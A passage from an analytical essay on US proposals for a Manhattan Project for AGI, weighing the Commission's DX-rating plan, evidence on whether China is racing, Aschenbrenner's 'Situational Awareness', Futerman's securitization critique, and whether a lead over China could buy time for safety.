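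FEMA tells businesses to place rated orders with their own subcontractors, so the companies that supply the factory with steel and copper would have to rearrange their production too. All DX orders have equal priority. If two conflict, the regulation gives precedence to the one due first, or to the one received first if both are due on the same day. SkyWater Technology summarises this rule as "first in, first out", which leaves out the due date. The Department of Commerce can also settle a conflict by issuing a directive, which takes precedence even over a DX rating.

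A DX rating would therefore be a strong tool for a single programme that was short of equipment. It would put AI ahead of most of what the armed forces buy. But it would not produce any more transformers or chips. If the government gave the rating to several competing AI companies, their orders would rank equally, and each company would gain only by displacing customers outside the programme. The rating also would not apply to the most important factories. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission's chapter containing the recommendation, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. An American rating could move a buyer up Nvidia's waiting list, but it could not compel a plant in Taiwan to make more chips for Nvidia.

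### How the commissioners explained it

Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American government, gave the simplest justification. When the report came out, he told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the US had to take this extremely seriously. He added that countries which are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, he also suggested streamlining the regulation of data centres. Neither of the Commission's instruments would do that, since a DX rating gives an order priority over others but has no effect on building permits.

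Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, gave a fuller account to Axios (2025) in February. Kuiken said that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been "contracts with industry". The Manhattan Project did rely on contractors such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but the government owned the works. Kuiken's description omits that an army general directed the whole project.

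Axios asked whether the commissioners had considered the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were risks along the way and said "We're gonna have to confront those issues". His preference does not answer the question, because American ownership would not help much if no government could control AGI. When asked about regulation, Schriver said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to it and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

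The interview took place shortly after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American investors and officials with a model that rivalled leading American ones. Axios asked whether this had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken said that when he first put the idea to his fellow commissioners, he told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for American intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

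Helberg made a factual claim about what China is doing, which evidence could show to be wrong. Kuiken argued instead that the US might not find out what China is doing in time, so it should act as if the threat were real. This argument has some merit, because governments do hide military programmes, and DeepSeek surprised many people who followed the subject. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in any technology where a rival's secret progress would be dangerous, and an absence of evidence could never count against it. A cheaper first response would be to look harder for evidence. In one of its ten key recommendations, the Commission does ask for a classified assessment of whether intelligence agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, and it lists oil stocks, energy storage and changes in factory production among the signs to watch. It does not ask for a similar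 assessment of China's work on AGI in any of the ten.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China could be racing in several senses. The Chinese state could be running or planning a national programme to reach AGI before the US. Chinese companies could be pursuing AGI for their own reasons. Or China could be trying to lead the world in AI, as it does in batteries and electric cars. Only a state AGI programme would closely match what the Commission asked Congress to create.

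The Commission's chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. After Google's AlphaGo program beat the best Chinese player at the board game Go in May 2017, Chinese commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy. The chapter also cites estimates that state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 exceeds $150 billion, and a further fund of $47.5 billion followed in May 2024. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in "Eastern Data Western Computing", a network of data centres in western China, where land and power are cheap, and more than $28.4 billion had come from other sources.

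None of this is specific to AGI. The 2017 plan's target for 2030 was a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $138 billion at the Commission's exchange rate. That target is large but conventional, and a government that expected machines to do nearly all cognitive work would probably have set a different one. The western data centres are partly meant to develop the region and relieve strained power grids in the east, and state-owned telecom companies are their main operators. The AI+ initiative is about using AI in existing industries.

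One journalist went through all 793 pages of the full report on the day it appeared and found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommend the American programme. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for what Helberg had told Reuters. He argued that a commission with good evidence would presumably have printed it, but he did not claim that China was not racing.

The chapter also contains errors that a specialist reader should have caught. It refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and says that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text". These errors are weak evidence against the recommendation, since someone who confuses the names of chatbots may still be right about Beijing. They matter a bit more than they otherwise would because the Commission published no argument about AGI, so readers have only its judgement to rely on.

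Some of the chapter's findings even suggest that China is not racing to build AGI. About fifty Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, far more than in the US, and the head of Baidu complained that "too many" of them were wasting computing power. A state in a hurry to reach AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips. Chinese regulators also make developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives politically "safe" answers, and submit thousands more that the model will refuse to answer. The chapter warns that these rules may hold the technology back. Luong and two colleagues had also found that most of the government funds meant to steer investment into AI and other strategic industries "fail to live up to their ambitions".

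The strongest evidence for the commissioners' view is historical. The Commission describes how China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through Project 596, a national crash programme, and how later state programmes produced a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. Since 2016 the Communist Party has been bringing research laboratories under tighter central control. China could therefore probably organise an AGI project quickly if its leaders wanted one, and the chips and data centres it is paying for now would help. This evidence supports Kuiken's caution but not Helberg's use of the present tense.

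More recent testimony contradicts Helberg more directly. At a House committee hearing in April 2026 titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they want to use AI as a tool and are working on the whole chain from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications.

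Chan was speaking about policymakers, and some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's aim, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was its first priority. These statements show that people in China are trying to build AGI, which critics of the Commission sometimes understate, but they don't show that China has a national programme to build it. OpenAI and other American companies had stated similar aims for years before the Commission proposed a US government programme.

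The Commission's own later work is consistent with this evidence. In March 2026 its research staff published *Two Loops*, a paper about China's open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Two Loops* describes a cycle in which open models take less computing power to use effectively, so Chinese manufacturers can deploy AI widely without the best chips. Factories that use AI then generate industrial data that competitors do not have, and developers can use the data to improve the models. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, adds in its report on the paper that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead worldwide usage rankings, and quotes the Commission's view that China can innovate "close to the frontier" despite its shortage of computing power.

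*Two Loops* still lists the 2024 definition of AGI among its key concepts, but the Commission's researchers fear that export controls could limit the computing power China has for training models and still fail to stop it from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. A crash programme to build AGI would address that problem only indirectly, at best. It would help if AGI arrived soon and made an industrial lead irrelevant, as Aschenbrenner expects. If AGI took another twenty years, the US would have put its money into AGI when the contest that mattered was in manufacturing. The Commission could say in its next annual report, due by 1 December 2026, whether it considers China reaching AGI first or China leading in manufacturing the greater danger.

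The open models are evidence about China's intentions. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best models secret. China has let its companies give away models that are near the frontier, and American rivals can download and study them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company that is behind may publish its weights to win users, and Beijing could stop the practice at any time. A sudden end to open releases, or an order to pool the leading companies' chips, would be much stronger evidence of a state-led race than a plan from 2017.

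Public statements can't settle whether China's government is racing to build AGI, because it could be running a secret programme and its policy may have changed since Chan testified. The available evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but nobody has shown that its government is racing to build it, which is the claim that would most help the Commission's case. The recommendation therefore has to rely on Kuiken's argument that China might start a race without warning, and that argument supports better intelligence and tighter security at least as well as it supports a Manhattan Project.

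### Compared with Aschenbrenner's plan

Because both proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, commentators often discuss them together. Their contents have surprisingly little in common.

| | Aschenbrenner | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence by about 2030 | AGI, with no date |
| Who builds it | One project that absorbs the leading companies | Companies working under contract |
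| Alignment | Unsolved, and a reason for government control | Not mentioned |
| Theft of weights | Nearly sufficient reason for the project | Not mentioned |
| Slowing down | Spend part of the lead on safety if necessary | Not mentioned |
| Allies | An inner circle that shares the work and acts as a check | Not mentioned |
| Terms for China | An offer once the US is clearly winning | None |

Length may explain some of these gaps, since a recommendation to Congress is much shorter than a 165-page essay. The Commission may also have expected officials to fill in the rest, as Kuiken told Axios. But it addressed allies and espionage in other recommendations and not in the one on AGI. Its recommendation on quantum technology, in the same list, provides for work with "key international partners" and "key allies". Another would bar Chinese investors from the boards of American technology startups,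 partly to reduce corporate espionage.

The omission of security is the hardest to defend if the Commission's purpose is to have AGI before China does, because a programme that pays companies to build it faster without protecting the weights could deliver it to both countries. Aschenbrenner would consider such a programme the worst way to spend the money. The recommendation also leaves out alignment, which was his reason for wanting a lead.

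The Commission's version is more cautious, though, about who should build AGI. Several companies would work under contract and remain separate, and Congress could let the contracts lapse. This largely answers Patel's objection that nationalization is hard to reverse.

It is uncertain whether Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission. His essays appeared in June 2024, early enough to influence the report, which was current as of 11 October, but too late to influence the February hearing on emerging technologies. Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to the other commissioners himself, but he did not say where he got it. Neither the published interview nor the text of the recommendation mentions Aschenbrenner. Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI had been circulating since at least 2023, so the shared name is weak evidence of influence. Both plans invoke a race with China, but the Commission's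 contains almost nothing that was distinctive in Aschenbrenner's.

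## From protecting humanity to protecting the nation

In 2023 Samuel Hammond wanted a Manhattan Project to protect humanity from AI, but the projects proposed in 2024 were mainly meant to protect the United States from China. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024), Gideon Futerman applied a theory from international relations about such shifts to "Situational Awareness". He concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting a dangerous idea of security and making the world he described more likely.

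### Securitization

The theory comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach other scholars call the Copenhagen School. They argue that an issue becomes a matter of security only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and other people accept this. Securitization, they write, "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*).

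The Covid lockdowns contain all the elements of the theory. Governments (the securitizing actors) told voters and legislators (the audience) that a virus (the threat) endangered the population (the referent object). On that basis they confined people to their homes, an extraordinary measure that hardly anyone would have accepted a few months earlier. Attempts to securitize an issue can also fail. Salter, writing about counter-terrorism programmes, takes three causes of failure from the original theory: the actor presents the case in the wrong form, the issue is unsuited to securitization, or the audience rejects the case.

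The number of deaths does not determine what people treat as a security issue. Futerman imagines a coal power station whose air pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. He accepts that material facts make some issues easier to securitize than others, so the theory doesn't imply that the threats are imaginary.

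Scholars disagree about what gives the word "security" its power. Some think the word is effective whoever uses it, while others think its effect depends on the speaker and the occasion. If it does depend on the speaker, Aschenbrenner's use of the word may have had less effect because he held no office when he wrote.

The referent object is usually a state, but it can be larger. In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver called securitization on this larger scale macrosecuritization. During the Cold War, for example, leaders on each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life and described many local conflicts as part of that struggle. Some macrosecuritizations concern a physical threat to everyone, such as nuclear war. Others rest on an "inclusive universalism", their term for a belief, such as liberalism, communism or Christianity, whose followers think it would improve everyone's life.

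### Three texts

The clearest example of AI presented as a danger to humanity is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. The table compares it with the two proposals of 2024.

| Text | Referent object | Threat | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement on extinction risk | Humanity | Extinction caused by AI | Treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
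| "Situational Awareness" | The US and "the free world"; in places, humanity | China or another dictatorship with superintelligence; also misaligned AI and new weapons | Bring the leading companies into one government-led project, stop theft and keep a lead |
| The Commission's recommendation | The US, by implication | China reaching AGI first, by implication | Fund a programme to acquire AGI through long contracts and a DX rating |

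Only Aschenbrenner's text contains a complete securitizing argument. The 2023 statement has a referent object and a threat but no extraordinary measure, since governments give priority to many things without breaking the usual rules. The Commission did not name the rival in the sentence calling for a race, and its members described the threat later in interviews. Its proposed measures are also fairly ordinary by the theory's standards, since Congress would appropriate the money in the normal way and the DX rating rests on a 1950 law.

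The table also shows that a text can have more than one referent object. Aschenbrenner's essays have at least two, and much of the debate about the essays is over which object would determine how officials acted.

### Why great powers fail to act together

Futerman took his main argument from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who finished his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto shortly before his death in 2023. Earlier, in *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) had proposed a security policy that would protect humankind, and warned that treating threats to everyone as matters of national security could make them worse. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that neglecting humanity's survival also undermines national security, because no state would survive the collapse of civilisation intact.

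Sears's thesis starts from the puzzle of why great powers have taken extraordinary action against some threats to humanity but not others. Belfield (2023), a colleague at Cambridge, calls the puzzle excellent in the tribute *Nathan Sears*. Of the ten cases Sears examined, Futerman describes four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet and ruin harvests). The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss, AI, global warming and the later campaign to declare a climate emergency.

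Sears says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to avert it, but states do too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. This definition combines agreement about a threat with action to reduce it, but great powers might agree that a danger threatens everyone and still fail to reduce it, or they might reduce it for other reasons. For example, the US and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but Belfield doubts that it should count as a success, because the Soviets cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears omitted a success, the control of missile defences. With only ten cases, one or two such changes could noticeably alter the pattern.

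According to the abstract of the thesis, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, success or failure depends mainly on whether the great powers reach a consensus. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to do it together. In each case Sears finds two competing accounts of the danger. One puts humanity's survival first and calls for mutual restraint, while the other puts the nation's survival first and calls for superiority over rivals. When leaders adopt the national account, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and joint action fails.

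Sears names three conditions that influence which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how powerful the domestic groups promoting each account are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. He tested this by closely studying atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the biological weapons convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He counted the AI case as a failure while it was still unfolding, and he died two months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

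### Atomic energy and the ozone layer

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the closest parallel to AI. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before an arms race began. After the war an American committee proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could then use nuclear power without competing for bomb material. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), every sign suggests that the proposal's designers were serious about it.

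President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a version of it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His opening words, which Lewis-Jones quotes, offered "a choice between the quick and the dead". Humanity was the referent object. But Baruch had added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations, and the US would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards. Neither government would take the first risk, and the Baruch Plan failed.

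Sears's explanation fits this case well, since each side could, with some reason, describe the other's proposal as a trick to gain or keep an advantage. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, emphasises timing more. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the article, explains that people did not yet agree in the 1940s that the bomb threatened all of humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, so giving them up was hard.

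The same author thinks nuclear weapons then persisted because each generation finds them a tolerable gamble. They seem to make major wars rarer, and the chance of a nuclear war in any one year may be low, although the risk adds up over time. AI could follow the same pattern if each improvement brought large profits and only a small additional risk. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also look beyond wording. They studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent.

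Efforts to protect the ozone layer went much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the gases, and in 1990 they agreed to stop producing the main ones. The US and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

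Scientists did persuade governments that the danger was shared, but governments also had little to lose by protecting humanity. Chlorofluorocarbons had no great military value, a few companies made most of them, and chemists could develop substitutes. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The comparison with atomic energy therefore does not show that describing the bomb differently would have persuaded Truman and Stalin to give it up.

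The other successes have a similar weakness as evidence about AI. Non-proliferation suited the countries that already had nuclear weapons because it limited the number of nuclear rivals. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the US still had a huge nuclear arsenal. Sears's cases are good evidence that great powers cooperate against a shared danger when they give up little power by doing so. They are weaker evidence that the national account causes the failures, since a tense rivalry could produce both. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan for its lessons about technologies such as AI, and they also expect structural features of the risks to make governance hard.

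### Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner

Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner presents AI in the way Sears found most likely to lead to failure. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in "Situational Awareness". The word "existential" appears seven times, but only one clearly refers to a danger AGI itself poses to humanity. Three refer to an "existential race" with China.

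These counts are crude. Aschenbrenner is predicting what the national security state will do, so he has to name it often, and he can describe a danger to everyone without using the word "humanity". Futerman's quotations are better evidence. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. He also sums up his position in the three principles of "AGI Realism". The first two treat superintelligence as a national security issue and call for American leadership, and the third is "We must not screw it up". In Futerman's reading, only the third concerns humanity. He says writers who want to protect humanity would normally present superintelligence itself as the threat, while Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat.

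Futerman goes too far when he writes that Aschenbrenner never convincingly makes humanity the thing to protect. Elsewhere in "Situational Awareness," Aschenbrenner names human self-destruction as the greatest existential risk, because superintelligence could give people new means of killing on a huge scale. He also says that a clear lead for the US and its allies would serve everyone. In these passages, humanity is the referent object, and the threat is what people of any country might do with new weapons.

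Futerman partly anticipates the objection. He grants that Aschenbrenner does not seem to be a pure nationalist and probably believes that a victory for American values would benefit the whole world, which would make his position an inclusive universalism. But Futerman thinks that in practice such beliefs lead to the same policies as nationalism, as they often did in the Cold War. This is his stronger point, because an official who agreed with all of "Situational Awareness" would build the Project and try to beat China whether the official cared more about protecting humanity or the nation.

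The disagreement about policy then depends on how hard alignment is. One reader who replied to Futerman said that Aschenbrenner sincerely considers China a greater danger than the intelligence explosion, because he is confident that researchers can solve alignment if they have some extra months. If Aschenbrenner is right about alignment, the main remaining question is who controls superintelligence, and it is reasonable to want a democracy to control it. But if alignment is much harder than that, an American victory would not protect anyone, including Americans. Futerman's argument depends on some pessimism about alignment, which he spends little time defending.

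Futerman is more persuasive on the options that Aschenbrenner leaves out. Aschenbrenner rejects a pause in AI development, saying such proposals "are clearly not the way". Futerman finds this circular because Aschenbrenner uses the struggle for national security to reject a pause, then uses the supposed impossibility of a pause to support treating AI as a struggle for national security. An argument for a crash programme should explain why a moratorium or a single international project could not work. Aschenbrenner objects to treaties on the grounds that a country could gain too much by cheating. That objection concerns how to verify an agreement and doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

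Futerman's own precedent has problems too. He answers the objection that time is short by noting that governments took only about a year to formulate and negotiate the Baruch Plan, but they failed to agree on it. He thinks agreement on AI might be easier. In 1946 the US already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not give up building one while it did. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so each side might prefer to keep the present balance of power. That argument works best if neither side is confident of winning, and Aschenbrenner was trying to convince Americans that they could win.

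Futerman also worries about secrecy. He writes that after atomic energy became a military matter, officials sidelined the scientists who wanted stronger controls, and he expects the same to happen to AI safety researchers inside the Project. He also doubts that a government that saw AI as a fight for survival would ever use its lead to make time for safety. In a later paper, he and Corin Katzke argue that such a race could provoke the conflicts it is meant to prevent.

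### The forecast as a cause

Aschenbrenner says he is describing what will happen. Futerman calls the forecast performative, meaning it helps produce the future it describes. If enough officials believe a race for superintelligence is under way, they will fund a project, other countries will respond, and a race will begin. He adds that a country can race without a real competitor. American officials in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's effort to build a bomb had failed.

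A second part of Futerman's argument is that if AGI proves ten or a hundred times more expensive than Aschenbrenner expects, only a very frightened government would pay for it. He infers that without such fear AGI might arrive much later, and that governments could agree to a pause without giving up much, by not starting the project. This argument depends on the high cost. If private companies can fund AGI themselves, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, development could continue quickly whether or not anyone had securitized it.

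The forecast could help bring about what it predicted only if it influenced people with power. Futerman concedes that Aschenbrenner was "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm" and that it was unclear how seriously people outside AI safety took him. An article in The Economist about "situational awareness" did not name him. There is also no good evidence that he influenced the Commission. Futerman answers that communities of experts matter more than individuals. Scientists helped to securitize the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and people concerned about AI safety already worked in governments and at organisations such as RAND. Futerman therefore wrote largely for them, to discourage them from supporting Aschenbrenner.

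Aschenbrenner compares his circle with "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller", which suggests that he wants his readers to have this kind of influence. Futerman finds the comparison unfortunate. Szilard and Oppenheimer helped create the bomb and later failed to secure the controls they wanted. Teller went on promoting larger weapons and, in the 1980s, promoted false claims about Soviet capabilities.

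### Replies to Futerman

Readers responded to both the style and the strategy of "Situational Awareness". One reader accepted many of its forecasts and was planning around them, but had a "pretty strong allergic reaction" to the way Aschenbrenner wrote. He objected to the suggestions that only a small elite understood the situation, that believers could become a hundred times richer and that the outcome was inevitable. These suggestions, along with launch-day praise that looked coordinated, made him suspect that Aschenbrenner was trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another reader replied that most of these were factual claims and that critics should show they were false. The first reader responded that a true claim can still be a bad answer, as when a financier answers questions about his accounts by saying how clever his staff are.

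A more sympathetic critic agreed with Futerman that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case by calling the national security approach inevitable, since people who saw AGI primarily as a threat to humanity might be able to cooperate with China. But the critic added that they might also fail, and still thought, though very uncertainly, that Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course.

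Another reader criticized the use of Sears. Futerman had written that national framings are "definitionally" dangerous, because they lead to macrosecuritization failure and the definition of failure includes an inadequate response to the threat. The reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was "quite slippery". He maintained that the real question was whether national framings cause the failures, and referred readers to Sears's case studies for evidence. Those cases don't settle the question, because the bomb and chlorofluorocarbons affected the balance of power so differently.

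The same reader asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a shared effort to protect humanity was likely. By then Donald Trump had chosen J.D. Vance as his running mate, and the reader thought national security officials might be the only people able to interest Republicans in AI safety. Futerman replied that pessimism about global cooperation was no reason to support an approach with such a poor record. He said AI safety groups had achieved most of their successes through ordinary politics, and that these included tests of dangerous capabilities, technical standards and international reports. None of this required declaring an emergency. Protecting model weights might not require it either, though officials would probably have to say that national security was at stake if they asked the NSA to guard a private company's servers.

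### Who speaks for humanity?

Even a campaign to protect everyone needs someone to decide what counts as protection. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but their subtitle asks whether the result would be "Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?". The Baruch Plan shows why the question is fair. Baruch spoke in humanity's name, but to the Soviet government his plan looked much like a way to protect American power, because it would have left the US as the only country with atomic bombs until the controls were in place and denied the Soviet Union a veto over its own punishment.

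Sears had similar doubts about his own work. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that he had glossed over differences between communities. He had noticed that nearly all the authors he cited were white, English-speaking men, and that concern with the far future could distract from societies that already face destruction, such as some indigenous peoples. He thought a global priority required a global discussion. Governments also use the language of humanity for their own purposes. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about China's part in global security debates, examines the effects of appeals to humanity, civilisation and nature in Chinese politics at home and abroad.

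In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to both framings. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks together to justify rapid military use of AI at lower safety standards. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr supported the use of the bomb against Japan, but he thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks of daily life. AI has no such agreed limit, and Khlaaf and Myers West say companies are setting their own.

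Their argument is a problem for Futerman as well as Aschenbrenner, because an emergency that threatens all of humanity could justify taking decisions away from the public at least as easily as a threat to one country. But it does not refute the case for protecting humanity, because a moratorium would restrict a few companies and legislatures could debate it openly.

### How states have framed AI since

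In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tested whether governments mean the same thing when they talk about AI safety. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the US and China, and linked terms that appeared within about fifteen words of each other. They measured which terms had the most connections and which were most closely associated with "safety".

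In the European texts, "high risk" was the most connected term, and the bodies and procedures that certify products were central. The American texts centred on "risk", and "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability", as in engineering. In the Chinese texts, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most closely linked to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things, so agreeing on vocabulary at a summit is weak evidence that they agree on a threat. However, much of the material concerns domestic regulation, and the American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The results are therefore a poor guide to how American officials think about AI and war.

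Statements about international competition come closer to Aschenbrenner's framing. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance, by then Vice President, warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the speech as an example of politicians equating AI leadership with national security, which it says creates a "nearly irresistible" argument against regulation. Companies have also used this argument. Amazon, for example, told the government that open markets and "technological dynamism" would serve national security best.

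Aschenbrenner expected officials who understood the threat to take control of the industry, but in these examples a similar threat became a reason to leave companies alone. Under the national framing, the US must stay ahead, and officials still have to decide whether companies would move faster under government control or without government interference. This is also a difficulty for Futerman's account, since he treats the Project as the natural result of national securitization.

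It is harder to tell whether other governments have adopted the same framing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. This agrees with the public evidence about China and supports Futerman's suggestion that one side can start racing without a competitor. Chinese leaders could hold such views privately, but while they stay silent in public, American officials would have some room to describe the problem differently.

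Once under way, a classified project could make the framing of AGI as a national security matter harder to challenge. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people with direct experience of a technology are harder to convince that it threatens national survival. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial AI for ordinary work and can compare official warnings with what they have seen. If the government moved the most advanced systems into secret programmes, the public would have to rely on officials for information about them, and claims of a threat to national survival would meet less resistance. This argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it, and military uses of AI could make such claims true as well as persuasive.

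## How a lead over China is supposed to buy safety

Futerman doubts that a government in a struggle for national survival would slow down to make AI safe, but Aschenbrenner thinks it could slow down if it were far enough ahead. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it. It might delay for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, or move much of its computing power from capability research to alignment.

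With a lead of only two months, he says, the US would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. A two-year lead would let it pause to make the important decisions properly. It would also let the US offer China a deal once it was clear who would win.

He objects to an early treaty because he thinks the incentive to cheat would be too strong, and he bases this on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by cheating. If both had disarmed completely, a secret crash programme could have given one of them a decisive advantage. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be as unstable as total disarmament.

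### The argument in months

Aschenbrenner does not put his claim as a formula, but it amounts to a subtraction:

remaining lead = L − D − T

L is the lead at the start, D is the delay the leader accepts for safety, and T is the time the rival gains through theft or by speeding up, all in months. If the result is negative, the rival has overtaken the leader.

| Case | L | D | T | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
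| Two-year lead, six-month delay | 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Two-month lead, six-month delay | 2 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Two-year lead, newest weights stolen | 24 | 0 | about 24 | about 0 |

In the last case the US has no lead left, and any delay would put it behind. T could even be larger than L if, as Aschenbrenner fears, China took fewer precautions with a stolen model and got through the intelligence explosion first.

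A developer that works at half speed for a year gives up about six months of its lead, as it would by stopping completely for six months.

A pause can set the US back further once AI does the research. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to work at about ten times the ordinary speed. Suppose the US gets them two months before China does. By the time China starts, the US is ahead by 20 months of ordinary progress. If the US then stops for six months, China makes 60 months of progress and ends up 40 months ahead. At ordinary speed, the same pause would have left the US only four months behind.

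A two-year lead changes this result, because the US could stop for six months while China was still working at ordinary speed. The US would lose only six months of ordinary progress, and China would still be 18 months away from having automated researchers of its own. A pause would set the US back far more once China's research had sped up, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a two-month lead would not be enough.

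But he also writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. The two statements are consistent, because a lead can be long enough to win a war but too short to allow a pause. If both are true, the leader has a strong reason not to stop, since a few more months of work might settle the contest permanently. The rival has an equally strong reason to use any pause to catch up, or to sabotage the leader before it resumes work.

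### What has to be true

For a lead to buy safety, at least five conditions have to hold:

- The leader knows roughly how far ahead it is.
- The lead survives theft.
- The rival does not speed up when the leader slows down.
- The leader is willing to spend the lead.
- The time it spends makes its AI safer.

Aschenbrenner argues at length for protecting the lead from theft but says much less about how officials would measure it. They may delay too long and lose the lead if they overestimate it, or not delay at all if they underestimate it. Kuiken gave the chance of a Chinese surprise as a reason to race, but it is also a reason to doubt that officials would know how long they could delay without losing the lead.

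It is also unclear what officials should measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks on which capabilities a country leads, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence makes up for weakness in all of these. That would be a good answer if superintelligence arrived soon, but officials deciding whether to delay would have to judge the lead before it arrived.

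### A model of the race

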